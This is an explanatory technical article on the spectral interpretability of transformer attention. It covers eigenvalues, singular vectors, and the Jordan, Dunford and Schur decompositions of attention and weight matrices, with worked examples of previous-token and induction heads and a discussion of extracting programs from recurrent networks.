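# Spectral interpretability of transformers: what eigenvalues and singular vectors of attention do and do not explain

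## What are attention's matrices, and what would count as meaningful structure in them?

Spectral interpretability studies trained transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, through the eigenvalues and singular vectors of their matrices. A transformer consists largely of matrices of learned numbers, and linear algebra has several standard ways to split a matrix into simpler pieces. Researchers hope these pieces match things the network does, such as copying a name or attending to the previous word. But every matrix can be split this way, including one full of random numbers, so the pieces may describe the matrix without explaining anything about the model. Whether they explain the model's behavior depends on the matrix.

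### One attention head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, $d$ is 768. From then on, each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The attention part of a layer moves information between positions, while the other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

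Attention happens in heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of very small transformers at the AI company Anthropic, rewrote a head's computation in the form that later spectral work builds on. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$, each only 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small, and takes their dot product as the score $s_{ij}$. Multiplying the two weight matrices together first, as $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, gives the same number straight from the stream:

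$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

(Models also divide by the square root of the head's dimension, a constant that changes nothing below.) The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The sum stops at $i$ because a language model may not read ahead. Finally the head applies a third matrix $W_V$ to every vector, averages the results with these weights, and sends the average through a fourth matrix $W_O$ back into the stream. With $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the head adds this to position $i$:

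$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

$W_{QK}$ determines where a head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it carries over. Both are 768 by 768 matrices in GPT-2 small, but each maps through a 64-dimensional bottleneck, so at least 704 of its 768 eigenvalues are zero. The equations leave out biases and layer normalisation, the rescaling of each stream vector before it enters a layer. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this into neighbouring weights, except for the division by the vector's size, which varies with the input.

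### Position, and three kinds of head

Nothing in the score formula depends on word order, so the model has to supply position some other way. GPT-2 uses absolute positions, adding a learned vector $p_i$ for each position to the stream at the start. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026), a single-author preprint, expands the resulting score $(x_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK}(x_j + p_j)$ into four terms, which all use the same matrix and pair content with content, content with position (in both orders), and position with position. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) instead subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance $i-j$ from each score, so $W_{QK}$ doesn't need to hold any information about position.

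RoPE (rotary position embedding) is the awkward case. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R(i-j)\, W_K\, x_j$$

where $R$ is the combined rotation. There is now a separate matrix for every distance, and $W_{QK}$ is only the one for distance zero. The Llama 3 models rotate every coordinate. Pythia, a family of open models popular in interpretability because its training checkpoints are public, rotates a quarter of them.

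A previous-token head attends to the token before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of whatever followed it. For example, after "Ada Lovelace … Ada" it raises the score of "Lovelace". Elhage and colleagues explained how this happens in two-layer models. A previous-token head in the first layer writes information about the preceding token into each position, and the induction head's keys use that information. The query from the second "Ada" therefore matches the position after the first "Ada". Several other groups had reproduced the general finding by early 2023. Researchers usually measure induction on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of language can't help.

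The third pattern is the attention sink, a position (usually the first token) that receives much attention but contributes little. Elhage and colleagues describe these default positions as having small value vectors, and their induction heads attend to the first token when there is no match. An Alignment Forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes the same behavior. An entry in $A$ can therefore be large even when almost no information moves between the two positions.

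### Four matrices with four different jobs

People compute spectra for four objects and use the word "attention" for all of them. In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens in the input.

| Object | Size | Fixed or changing? | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query–key matrix $W_{QK}$ | $d \times d$ | Fixed after training | Takes two stream vectors and returns one number |
| Output–value matrix $W_{OV}$ | $d \times d$ | Fixed after training | Takes a stream vector and returns an addition to the stream |
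| Attention matrix $A$ | $n \times n$ | New for every input | Mixes positions, with the same weights for every coordinate |
| Layer Jacobian $J$ | up to $nd \times nd$ | New for every input | Takes a small change in the stream before a layer and returns the change after it |

The Jacobian is the matrix of a layer's partial derivatives, its best linear approximation around one particular input, and it depends on the other three matrices. If we hold every $A$ fixed and ignore the MLP and the normalisation, the block of the Jacobian that links position $j$ to position $i$ is the sum over heads of $A_{ij} W_{OV}$, plus the identity matrix when $i = j$. In the real layer, changing $x_j$ also changes the attention scores, and this change depends on $W_{QK}$. A result about the Jacobian's eigenvalues is therefore not evidence about $W_{QK}$ alone. Li (2026) makes this distinction in the preprint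 *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* when comparing his analysis of $W_{QK}$ with Fernando and Guitchounts's study of the residual-stream Jacobian.

The two fixed matrices have the same shape and are easy to confuse. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), another single-author preprint, treats $W_{OV}$ as an operator on the stream and $W_{QK}$ as a form that scores pairs. When a head takes in an eigenvector of $W_{OV}$, it writes out the same direction, rescaled. Eigenvectors of $W_{QK}$ can't be interpreted this way because the model never feeds the output of $W_{QK}$ back into the stream. The real ones still have a meaning, though a less informative one. If $v$ is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $v^\top W_{QK} v = \lambda$, so two positions whose streams both equal $v$ have a score of $\lambda$ with each other.

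### Eigenvectors, singular vectors and normality

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

stretches $(1,1)$ by 3 and leaves $(1,-1)$ as it was, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Eigenvalues can also be complex, which is how rotation shows up. A quarter turn of the plane rescales no real direction, and its eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$.

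Singular vectors come in pairs, an input direction and an output direction, with a non-negative gain between them called the singular value. The two directions need not have anything to do with each other. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends $(0,1)$ to $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$ to zero. Its singular values are 3 and 0, and both of its eigenvalues are 0. A head with a $W_{OV}$ like this would strongly convert one feature into a different one, but its eigenvalues would be the same as those of a head that does nothing.

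Elhage and colleagues made an error that illustrates the difference between eigenvalues and singular values. Swapping the order of two matrices in a product preserves the nonzero eigenvalues, and their software used this fact to save time. But it also made a similar swap while computing a norm, which depends on singular values, and the swap changes those. As a result, one diagram of how strongly heads feed into one another was wrong. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a second head in the layer below.

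A matrix is normal if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors (complex ones allowed). The symmetric example above is normal, and so is any rotation. For normal matrices the singular values are just the sizes of the eigenvalues, and nothing much can go wrong. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.8, suggest gentle shrinking. One application sends $(0,1)$ to $(10, 0.8)$, ten times longer. Under repeated application the vector keeps growing to about 27 times its starting length at the sixth step, and only at the 44th does it fall below the length it began with. The eigenvectors are $(1,0)$ and $(100,-1)$, which are almost parallel, so writing $(0,1)$ in terms of them takes two huge pieces that nearly cancel. The eigenvalues are correct about the distant future and misleading about the next step. A transformer applies each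 layer once, so the next step is usually the one that matters. The Jordan, Dunford and Schur forms are ways of keeping the information that a bare list of eigenvalues drops.

Nothing in attention's design requires any of its four matrices to be normal. Elhage and colleagues proposed positive eigenvalues of the output–value circuit as a sign of copying, but warned that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it supposedly copies.

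### Which numbers belong to the model

It might seem simpler to study $W_Q$ and $W_K$ directly, since those are what the computer stores. The trouble is that queries and keys live in a private space inside the head, and only their dot products leave it. Pick any invertible matrix $G$, replace $W_Q$ by $G W_Q$ and replace $W_K$ by $G^{-\top} W_K$. Then

$$(G W_Q)^\top (G^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top G^\top G^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

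Every score is unchanged, and so is $A$, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves for a standard attention layer. But the entries and singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the lengths of the keys and the angles between keys can all change. In Li's numerical check, a random $G$ left the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ the same to about fourteen decimal places but changed the lengths of the raw matrices' columns.

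Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a rule that any quantity altered by a change that preserves the model's function belongs to the parameterisation, not the model. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosine similarity between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that have identical outputs. They accept that the method works in practice but dispute that the angles between keys can explain why. They also grant the objection that training produces one particular set of weights and its geometry is a fact about those weights, but argue that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry recurs across training runs.

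With RoPE, any $G$ still leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged, but the scores at other distances stay the same only if $G^\top$ commutes with the rotations. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, an extended abstract for a NeurIPS workshop, shows that this leaves only a rotation within each pair of coordinates and a rescaling that enlarges the keys as much as it shrinks the queries. Any other $G$ yields a second head with the same $W_{QK}$ and the same eigenvalues but different attention, so the spectrum of $W_{QK}$ is at best a partial description of a head in a RoPE model. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ as a complete description, which is correct for the attention formula it starts from. In many recent models, several query heads also share one key head, which restricts $G$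 further, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out. $W_V$ and $W_O$ have a similar freedom, but the positional scheme doesn't affect it because those matrices act after the head has computed its attention weights.

The residual stream has coordinates too. If we double every stream vector and adjust the weights to keep the outputs the same, $W_{OV}$ doesn't change, because it takes in one stream vector and gives out another. $W_{QK}$ takes in two stream vectors and gives out a number, so it and its eigenvalues shrink to a quarter. In general, if $x$ becomes $Rx$, then $W_{OV}$ becomes $R W_{OV} R^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. $W_{QK}$ becomes $R^{-\top} W_{QK} R^{-1}$, which is congruent to the original matrix (*Equivalence and normal forms of bilinear forms* (2013) gives the definition), and congruent matrices can have quite different eigenvalues. *Contravariance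 Theory* (2026) describes the change from $x$ to $Rx$ for an idealised network that allows any invertible $R$.

This problem is limited in practice because layer normalisation divides by the ordinary length of a vector. The changes of basis that remain free in a real model are therefore essentially rotations, which preserve the eigenvalues and singular values of both matrices. Still, the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ depend on the ordinary dot product in a way that those of $W_{OV}$ do not. Adding a constant to a whole row of scores also does not change the softmax output, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) makes explicit, so a component of $W_{QK}$ that contributes only such constants affects the spectrum but not attention.

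### Four tests

A pattern in one of these spectra may survive the changes of coordinates and still be meaningless. Four checks can sort most such findings: whether the pattern exceeds a null model (a randomised matrix that keeps chosen properties of the real one), whether it predicts behaviour, whether removing it changes behaviour as predicted, and whether it adds anything to simpler statistics.

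A case from GPT-2 shows what happens without a null model. Migliarini had looked at one head's symmetric part, $S = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top)$, found that 33 of its 64 largest eigenvalues were negative, and suggested that these explained why the head suppresses certain tokens. O'Desky then inspected 9,512 heads in fourteen models. In every one, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of $S$ were negative. The reason is school algebra:

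$$x^\top S x = q^\top k = \tfrac{1}{4}\|q + k\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\|q - k\|^2$$

where $q$ and $k$ are the query and key of the same vector $x$. A 64-dimensional head therefore contributes 64 positive squares and 64 negative ones, for practically any weights, provided the head's dimension is at most half the stream's. The even split reflects how people build attention heads and shows no learning. The sizes of the eigenvalues may still carry something.

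Null values are also often far from zero. One example is the ratio of the Frobenius norm of $W_{QK}$'s antisymmetric part to that of the whole matrix. For random weights, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts are about equally large, so this ratio is about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707. A head with a ratio of 0.7 may look strongly "directional", but random weights give about the same value. Li's null model keeps each head's singular values and randomises its directions, and 141 of GPT-2's 144 heads clearly differ from it on at least one of two measures. That is reassuring, but because training changes nearly every head, a difference from chance is little help in working out what any one head does.

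Prediction is a stricter test of whether structure is meaningful. Bento computes from the weights alone how much a RoPE head's scoring matrix varies with distance, relative to $W_{QK}$, and compares this with how strongly the head performs induction. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation ranges from −0.55 to −0.74, so induction heads are mostly heads with little positional variation. But the measure is too coarse to pick them out precisely. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads are all included only if we take the 30% of heads with the least variation. Predictions made in advance deserve extra weight, partly because they can fail. Li preregistered the prediction that the $W_{QK}$ of induction heads would be strongly antisymmetric, but the correlation in GPT-2 was −0.50, contrary to the prediction.

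Correlations don't show whether the model uses the structure, but ablation can test this. Wang scores how well the directions one component writes align with those another reads, pools these scores over all heads, and extracts a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting this subspace removed between 82% and 96% of induction ability in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. But ablation only shows what a trained model depends on. When Li trained small two-layer models under penalties that nearly removed a particular spectral structure, the models still learned the task, though more slowly and in a different way.

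The last test, and the one spectral work most easily skips, is whether eigenvalues add anything to a simpler measure. A matrix's eigenvalues sum to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. In a table of how each token affects every token's score, the diagonal entries are each token's effect on its own score, so the average eigenvalue is just the average of these effects. Li applies the test to complex eigenvalues. In GPT-2, heads whose $W_{QK}$ has a larger imaginary share in its eigenvalues tend to be better previous-token heads, with a correlation of +0.29. After he controls for the antisymmetric share, which can be computed without eigenvalues, the correlation is −0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.51 to +0.08.

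## What do the Jordan and Dunford decompositions add to eigenvalues?

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ converts one feature into another with a gain of 3, but it has the same eigenvalues as the zero matrix. The Jordan, Dunford and Schur forms all exist for every square matrix and record this conversion as well as the eigenvalues. However, a tiny change to the matrix can erase what the Jordan and Dunford forms record, so they are poorly suited to trained matrices.

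### Three ways to record what eigenvalues miss

The Jordan form is for matrices that run short of eigenvectors. When an eigenvalue $\lambda$ occurs several times, it may have fewer independent eigenvectors than occurrences. The form makes up the difference with chains of vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_m$ for which

$$A v_1 = \lambda v_1, \qquad A v_k = \lambda v_k + v_{k-1} \quad (k \ge 2)$$

Only $v_1$ is an eigenvector. In the example above, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ form a chain of length two with $\lambda = 0$, because the matrix sends $(0,1)$ to $(3,0)$ and $(3,0)$ to zero. If we use the vectors in the chains as a basis, the matrix splits into diagonal blocks, one per chain. Each block has its chain's $\lambda$ along the diagonal and ones just above it. A matrix is diagonalisable if all its chains have length one.

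Chains matter most when we apply the matrix repeatedly. With eigenvalue 0, each application sends every vector in the chain to the next one, and the last vector to zero. With other eigenvalues, $k$ applications turn $v_2$ into $\lambda^k v_2 + k\lambda^{k-1} v_1$. Even when $|\lambda|$ is below 1, the factor $k$ can make the result grow considerably before the powers of $\lambda$ shrink it.

The Dunford decomposition, also called Jordan–Chevalley, collects the same information into two matrices:

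$$A = D + N, \qquad DN = ND$$

Here $D$ is diagonalisable and $N$ is nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero. In Jordan coordinates, $D$ is the diagonal and $N$ consists of the 1s just above it. The pair $D, N$ is unique, even though a matrix has many Jordan bases. *On the Jordan–Chevalley decomposition of a matrix* (2022) proves this by supposing that $D' + N'$ is a second such decomposition, so that $D - D' = N' - N$. All four matrices commute, so the left side is diagonalisable and the right side is nilpotent, and only the zero matrix is both. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs only one polynomial $f$ with $f(A) = 0$, not the eigenvalues. The algorithm took a few milliseconds on a 15 by 15 matrix whose eigenvalues can only be approximated.

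Nelson Dunford extended the splitting to infinite-dimensional spaces, where operators that have one are called spectral operators. *On the Jordan-Chevalley-Dunford decomposition of operators in type I Murray-von Neumann algebras* (2025) proves that a unique splitting exists in another infinite-dimensional setting.

The Schur form is

$$A = Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, $Q^*$ is its conjugate transpose, $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and $N$ is zero except above the diagonal. Since $Q$ preserves lengths, the squared entries on both sides have the same sum:

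$$\|A\|_F^2 = \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2 + \|N\|_F^2$$

We can therefore find the size of $N$, called Henrici's departure from normality, without computing $Q$. Dividing this size by $\|A\|_F$ gives a ratio between 0 and 1.

The second part of both the Dunford and Schur decompositions is written $N$, but the two matrices are different. Dunford's $N$ is zero for every diagonalisable matrix, while Schur's is zero only for normal ones. The earlier matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and a 10 in its upper corner is diagonalisable because its eigenvalues are distinct. Its Dunford $N$ is therefore zero, and its Schur $N$ contains the 10.

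### A previous-token head on three tokens

Take a perfect previous-token head and an input of three tokens. The first token has nothing before it, so it attends to itself:

$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The causal mask, which stops tokens from reading ahead, makes every attention matrix lower-triangular, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, as Li (2026) notes in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*. For $A_0$, they are 1, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 1 is $(1,1,1)$, because every row sums to 1. The only eigenvector for 0 is $(0,0,1)$, and $A_0$ sends $(0,1,0)$ to it, so these two vectors form a chain. Applying $A_0$ once moves content from position 2 to position 3, and applying it again removes that content.

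The Dunford decomposition is

$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a short calculation confirms that $N^2 = 0$ and $DN = ND = 0$. This is quite readable. $D$ is what we get by applying the head over and over, when every position ends up reading the first token. $N$ is a correction at position 3 that takes away the first token and puts in the second. So $D$ alone would describe an attention sink, and the previous-token behaviour is all in $N$, which has norm $\sqrt 2$.

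Softmax weights are never exactly zero on paper, so a trained head would look more like this:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.99 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.98 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

No entry has changed by more than 0.02, and $A_1$ is still recognizably a previous-token head. But its eigenvalues are now 1, 0.01 and 0.02. Since they are all different, every chain has length one, so $D = A_1$ and $N = 0$.

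The transfer from position 2 to position 3 is still in the matrix, but now in the eigenvectors. Those for 0.01 and 0.02 are $(0,1,-98)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which point along almost the same line, about 0.6 degrees apart. To follow content at position 2, we write

$$(0,1,0) = (0,1,-98) + 98\,(0,0,1)$$

and multiply the first piece by 0.01 and the second by 0.02. At position 3 this gives $-0.98 + 1.96 = 0.98$, which is the attention weight we started from. Two eigenvalues that look negligible have produced the head's main effect, through large pieces that partly cancel.

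The Schur form barely changes between $A_0$ and $A_1$. For causal attention we don't have to compute it, because listing the tokens in reverse order makes the matrix upper-triangular. $\Lambda$ then holds each token's attention to itself, and $N$ holds its attention to earlier tokens. In $A_0$ the squared entries sum to 3 and the squared eigenvalues to 1, so the Henrici share is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.816. In $A_1$ the sums are 2.941 and 1.0005, and the share is 0.812.

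| Matrix | Norm of Dunford's $N$ | Norm of Schur's $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, eigenvalues 3 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, with a 10 in the corner | 0 | 10 |
| One feature converted into another, gain 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Perfect previous-token head, $A_0$ | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Slightly blurred previous-token head, $A_1$ | 0 | 1.393 |
| Every token attends to the first | 0 | 1.414 |

The last row shows that the Henrici departure cannot distinguish a pure attention sink from a perfect previous-token head, since both have exactly the same value. For causal attention, the departure depends only on the sizes of the off-diagonal weights, not their positions, so it is the same for any head in which each token after the first attends only to a single earlier token. It therefore does badly here on the test of whether a spectral measure adds anything to simpler statistics. Dunford's $N$ does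 distinguish the two heads, but only when the eigenvalues are exactly tied. A more stable way to distinguish them is to subtract only the sink matrix $D$, as Li does for trained heads. This leaves nothing of the pure sink, while the remainder for $A_1$ differs from the original $N$ by only 0.03.

### Why trained matrices almost never have a nilpotent part

There is nothing special about $A_1$. A 2 by 2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ has a repeated eigenvalue only if

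$$(a-d)^2 + 4bc = 0$$

and larger matrices have a longer polynomial equation of the same kind. The matrices that satisfy it form a thin surface in the space of all matrices, and a random draw from any continuous distribution misses that surface with probability 1. Mathematicians call distinct eigenvalues generic for this reason. Training isn't a random draw, and an optimiser may well be heading for a matrix with a repeated eigenvalue. But it starts from random numbers and takes a finite number of noisy steps, so we should expect it to stop near the surface, not on it. An exact Dunford decomposition of a trained matrix will then usually return $D = A$ and $N = 0$, and we have learned nothing beyond the eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

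The condition number of a matrix is its largest stretch divided by its smallest. For a matrix of eigenvectors, it measures how close they are to coinciding. This eigenvector condition number is 1 for a normal matrix (with eigenvectors of length 1) and infinite for one with a Jordan chain. *An Encoder-Transformer Architecture for Recognition of the Jordan Structure of a Matrix* (Trojanowski and Wojtylak, 2026) quotes a theorem of Banks and colleagues that, for any $d \times d$ matrix, some change of relative size at most $\delta$ brings this number down to $4d^{3/2}(1 + 1/\delta)$ or less. So some arbitrarily small change always breaks a Jordan chain, and rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic are enough to break one.

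Rounding can occasionally give a diagonalizable attention matrix a nilpotent part. The matrix's eigenvalues are the self-attention weights, and if the computer stores these with few digits, two small ones may round to the same number. The nilpotent part that then appears would vanish with more digits, so it results from the number format rather than from the head.

The fixed weight matrices look like an exception. Each $W_{OV}$ in GPT-2 small has at least 704 eigenvalues that are exactly zero, and training cannot separate them, so Jordan chains seem almost inevitable.

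But a chain of length two with eigenvalue 0 requires a vector $x$ that survives one application of $W_{OV}$ and disappears at the second. We can write the second application as

$$W_{OV}^2\, x = W_O\,(W_V W_O)\,W_V\, x$$

where the matrix in brackets is only 64 by 64. Suppose it is invertible. Then $W_O$ can't send any nonzero vector to zero, because $W_V W_O$ would do so too. If the whole product is zero, it follows that $(W_V W_O) W_V x = 0$, hence $W_V x = 0$, and $x$ had already disappeared at the first application. There is no chain. The zero eigenvalue has 704 independent eigenvectors, which span everything that $W_V$ ignores. The other 64 eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ are those of $W_V W_O$, and these are generically distinct. So $W_{OV}$ is diagonalisable, and its Dunford $N$ is zero in spite of the 704 ties. The same argument covers $W_{QK}$, with $W_K W_Q^\top$ in the middle.

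The small matrix $W_V W_O$ measures how much of its own output a head could read back. It is zero in the 2 by 2 example with gain 3, because the example matrix reads one coordinate and writes only to the other. For a real head, $W_{OV}^2$ would be zero only if every direction the head writes to were exactly perpendicular to every direction it reads from.

Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, a preprint about applying $W_{OV}$ twice, provide some evidence from trained models. In all 7,304 heads of nine models, $W_O$ and $W_V$ each had full rank to numerical precision, which is necessary but not sufficient for $W_V W_O$ to be invertible. They also surveyed six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters and found that in 4% to 8% of heads $W_{OV}^2$ is close to a multiple of $W_{OV}$. Such a head is nearly a rescaled projection, which is diagonalisable. Among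 these 881 heads, the smallest ratio of the norm of $W_{OV}^2$ to that of $W_{OV}$ was 0.014, whereas a nilpotent head with $W_{OV}^2 = 0$ would have a ratio of 0. But all but one of the 881 had a higher ratio than the median head in the same model, so this is weak evidence about the remaining 92% to 96% of heads.

### Looking for chains that are only approximate

An obvious repair is to accept approximate chains, but the eigenvalues are a poor guide to how close a matrix is to having one. Take an $n \times n$ Jordan block with eigenvalue 0 and put a small number $\varepsilon$ in its bottom-left corner. Now try an eigenvector of the form $(1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots, \lambda^{n-1})$. The first $n-1$ rows hold for any $\lambda$, and the last one requires

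$$\lambda^n = \varepsilon$$

The $n$ eigenvalues, which were all zero, now lie on a circle of radius $\varepsilon^{1/n}$. With $n = 2$, a change of 0.0001 moves them 0.01 away from zero. With $n = 16$, a change of $10^{-16}$, about the size of a double-precision rounding error, moves them 0.1 away. Pseudospectra measure this sensitivity, and Li used the $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ law on Jordan blocks to check the software that computes pseudospectra.

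The causal mask gives attention some protection that $W_{OV}$ lacks, because it keeps that corner at zero. Changes on or below the diagonal move the eigenvalues only by as much as they change the diagonal. In $A_1$, the eigenvalues moved by only 0.01 and 0.02.

For $A_1$, we can recover the lost nilpotent part by using a tolerance. If we treat 0.01 and 0.02 as the same eigenvalue and set both to their average, 0.015, the remainder has norm 1.39 and its square has norm 0.00005. The remainder is therefore nilpotent for practical purposes, and it is close to the $N$ of the perfect head. But we have to choose which eigenvalues to group, which was easy here because 0.01 and 0.02 are close together and far from 1. If a head's self-attention weights are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, there is no natural cutoff, and different tolerances will give different nilpotent parts.

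Trojanowski and Wojtylak make the approximate question precise. For a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in one cluster, they look for the longest chain in any Jordan matrix that is within a set distance of the matrix after a change of coordinates. They limit the condition number of the coordinate change to 200 times the dimension. Without a limit, one could find a long chain near almost any tight cluster of eigenvalues, but the coordinates could be too distorted for the chain to mean much.

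They trained a small transformer on synthetic matrices to estimate this length. With noise between 0.01 and 0.1, it got the length exactly right for 84% to 90% of matrices in the sizes used for its main training, and for 75% to 78% in sizes they added later. The largest matrices were 35 by 35. On one family of matrices built differently, accuracy fell to 25% when the eigenvalues were closest together, though 93% of answers were still within one of the correct length. They did not apply the transformer to the weights of a language model, which would first require isolating a cluster of eigenvalues.

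### Reading programs out of recurrent networks

Approximate Jordan form has had one real success in interpretability, on small recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden vector $h$, which it updates by the same rule at every step. If the rule is linear, it is

$$h_i = W h_{i-1} + V x_i + b$$

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained networks like this on simple tasks with lists of numbers, then automatically converted the networks into Python programs.

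Their method uses the same kind of freedom that exists inside an attention head. For any invertible $S$, we can replace $h$ by $Sh$ and $W$ by $S W S^{-1}$, then adjust the neighbouring weights, without changing what the network computes. Trained weights look random partly because training arrives at an arbitrary $S$. The method chooses an $S$ that brings $W$ close to Jordan form, simplifies the remaining weights, and rounds any within 0.01 of an integer. It then matches the hidden states to integers or bits and searches for a short formula that reproduces the update.

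One task was to output the sum of the last five numbers. Without the clean-up, the extracted program contained lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190`. With it, the program stores the newest number, shifts the four older ones by one place, and adds up all five. That shift is a 5 by 5 Jordan block. The algorithm can't be inferred from the block's eigenvalues, which are all zero, but it can be read in full from the Jordan chain. This is the best evidence that Jordan structure adds something to eigenvalues.

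The trained $W$ never contains an exact chain, of course. Michaud and colleagues illustrate the problem with

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ \delta & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For any nonzero $\delta$, this matrix has two eigenvectors, $(1, \sqrt\delta)$ and $(1, -\sqrt\delta)$, which get closer together as $\delta$ shrinks. At $\delta = 0$ only one eigenvector remains, and a Jordan chain replaces the other. Their algorithm therefore uses a tolerance of 0.7, treating the matrix as a chain whenever $|\delta| < 0.7$ and grouping eigenvalues that lie within 0.7 of each other.

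That is a very large tolerance, since the eigenvalues are already $\pm 0.71$ at $\delta = 0.5$. The tolerance does no direct damage because the approximate chains only determine the coordinates, and changing coordinates doesn't change the network's behaviour. A bad choice of coordinates makes the program messier. It probably also helps that many of the tasks need eigenvalues such as 0, for dropping an item, and 1, for keeping a running total, which are more than 0.7 apart.

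The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples but failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The benchmark left out every task that the recurrent networks had not learned perfectly, so 52% is the success rate for extracting an algorithm from a network that definitely has one. The test of faithfulness is strict because the program must perform the network's task with 100% accuracy. The method succeeded on all eleven tasks that involve summing the last few numbers or recalling the number from a few steps back, which suit a linear update well. It failed on minimum, maximum and majority. Michaud and colleagues report that the clean-up steps were sometimes necessary for success, but Jordan form is only one of five such steps, and how much it contributed is unclear.

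### Why this doesn't carry over to transformers

Michaud and colleagues leave transformers to future work, and scale is only one of the obstacles. A recurrent network applies the same $W$ at every step, so the powers $W^2$ and $W^3$, which Jordan chains describe, correspond to repeated steps the network takes. A transformer has different matrices in every layer. The square of a head's $W_{OV}$ describes the head reading its own output, which can't happen within one pass through the model because that output only reaches later layers. Feng and Li attach the same caveat to their near-projections, and say that their results don't establish that the model composes these operators or that its predictions depend on the pattern.

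Jordan form also has a problem with coordinates, because Jordan chains usually aren't perpendicular and using them as coordinates stretches the space. This is allowed in a linear recurrent network, but layer normalisation essentially limits us to rotations of the residual stream. The real Schur form has the advantage of needing only a rotation. But the same rotation has to be used for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and for the MLPs, and the one that makes the first head's $W_{OV}$ triangular will leave the others dense. Inside a single head, any invertible change of coordinates is allowed, so we could put the small matrix $W_V W_O$ into Jordan form, but this matrix again describes a head reading its own output.

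The recurrent networks were also tiny. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed a hidden vector of only one number, and the largest needed 81. Where the update rule was not linear, the method computed $W$ as if it were. In a transformer, the attention matrix that mixes positions changes with every input. The layer Jacobian describes the whole layer at once, but it can be large. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses 4,096 by 4,096 Jacobians for Llama, averaged over 1,000 inputs. At that size, the Schur form is the practical choice because it is stable enough for a researcher to edit the eigenvalues and reconstruct the matrix.

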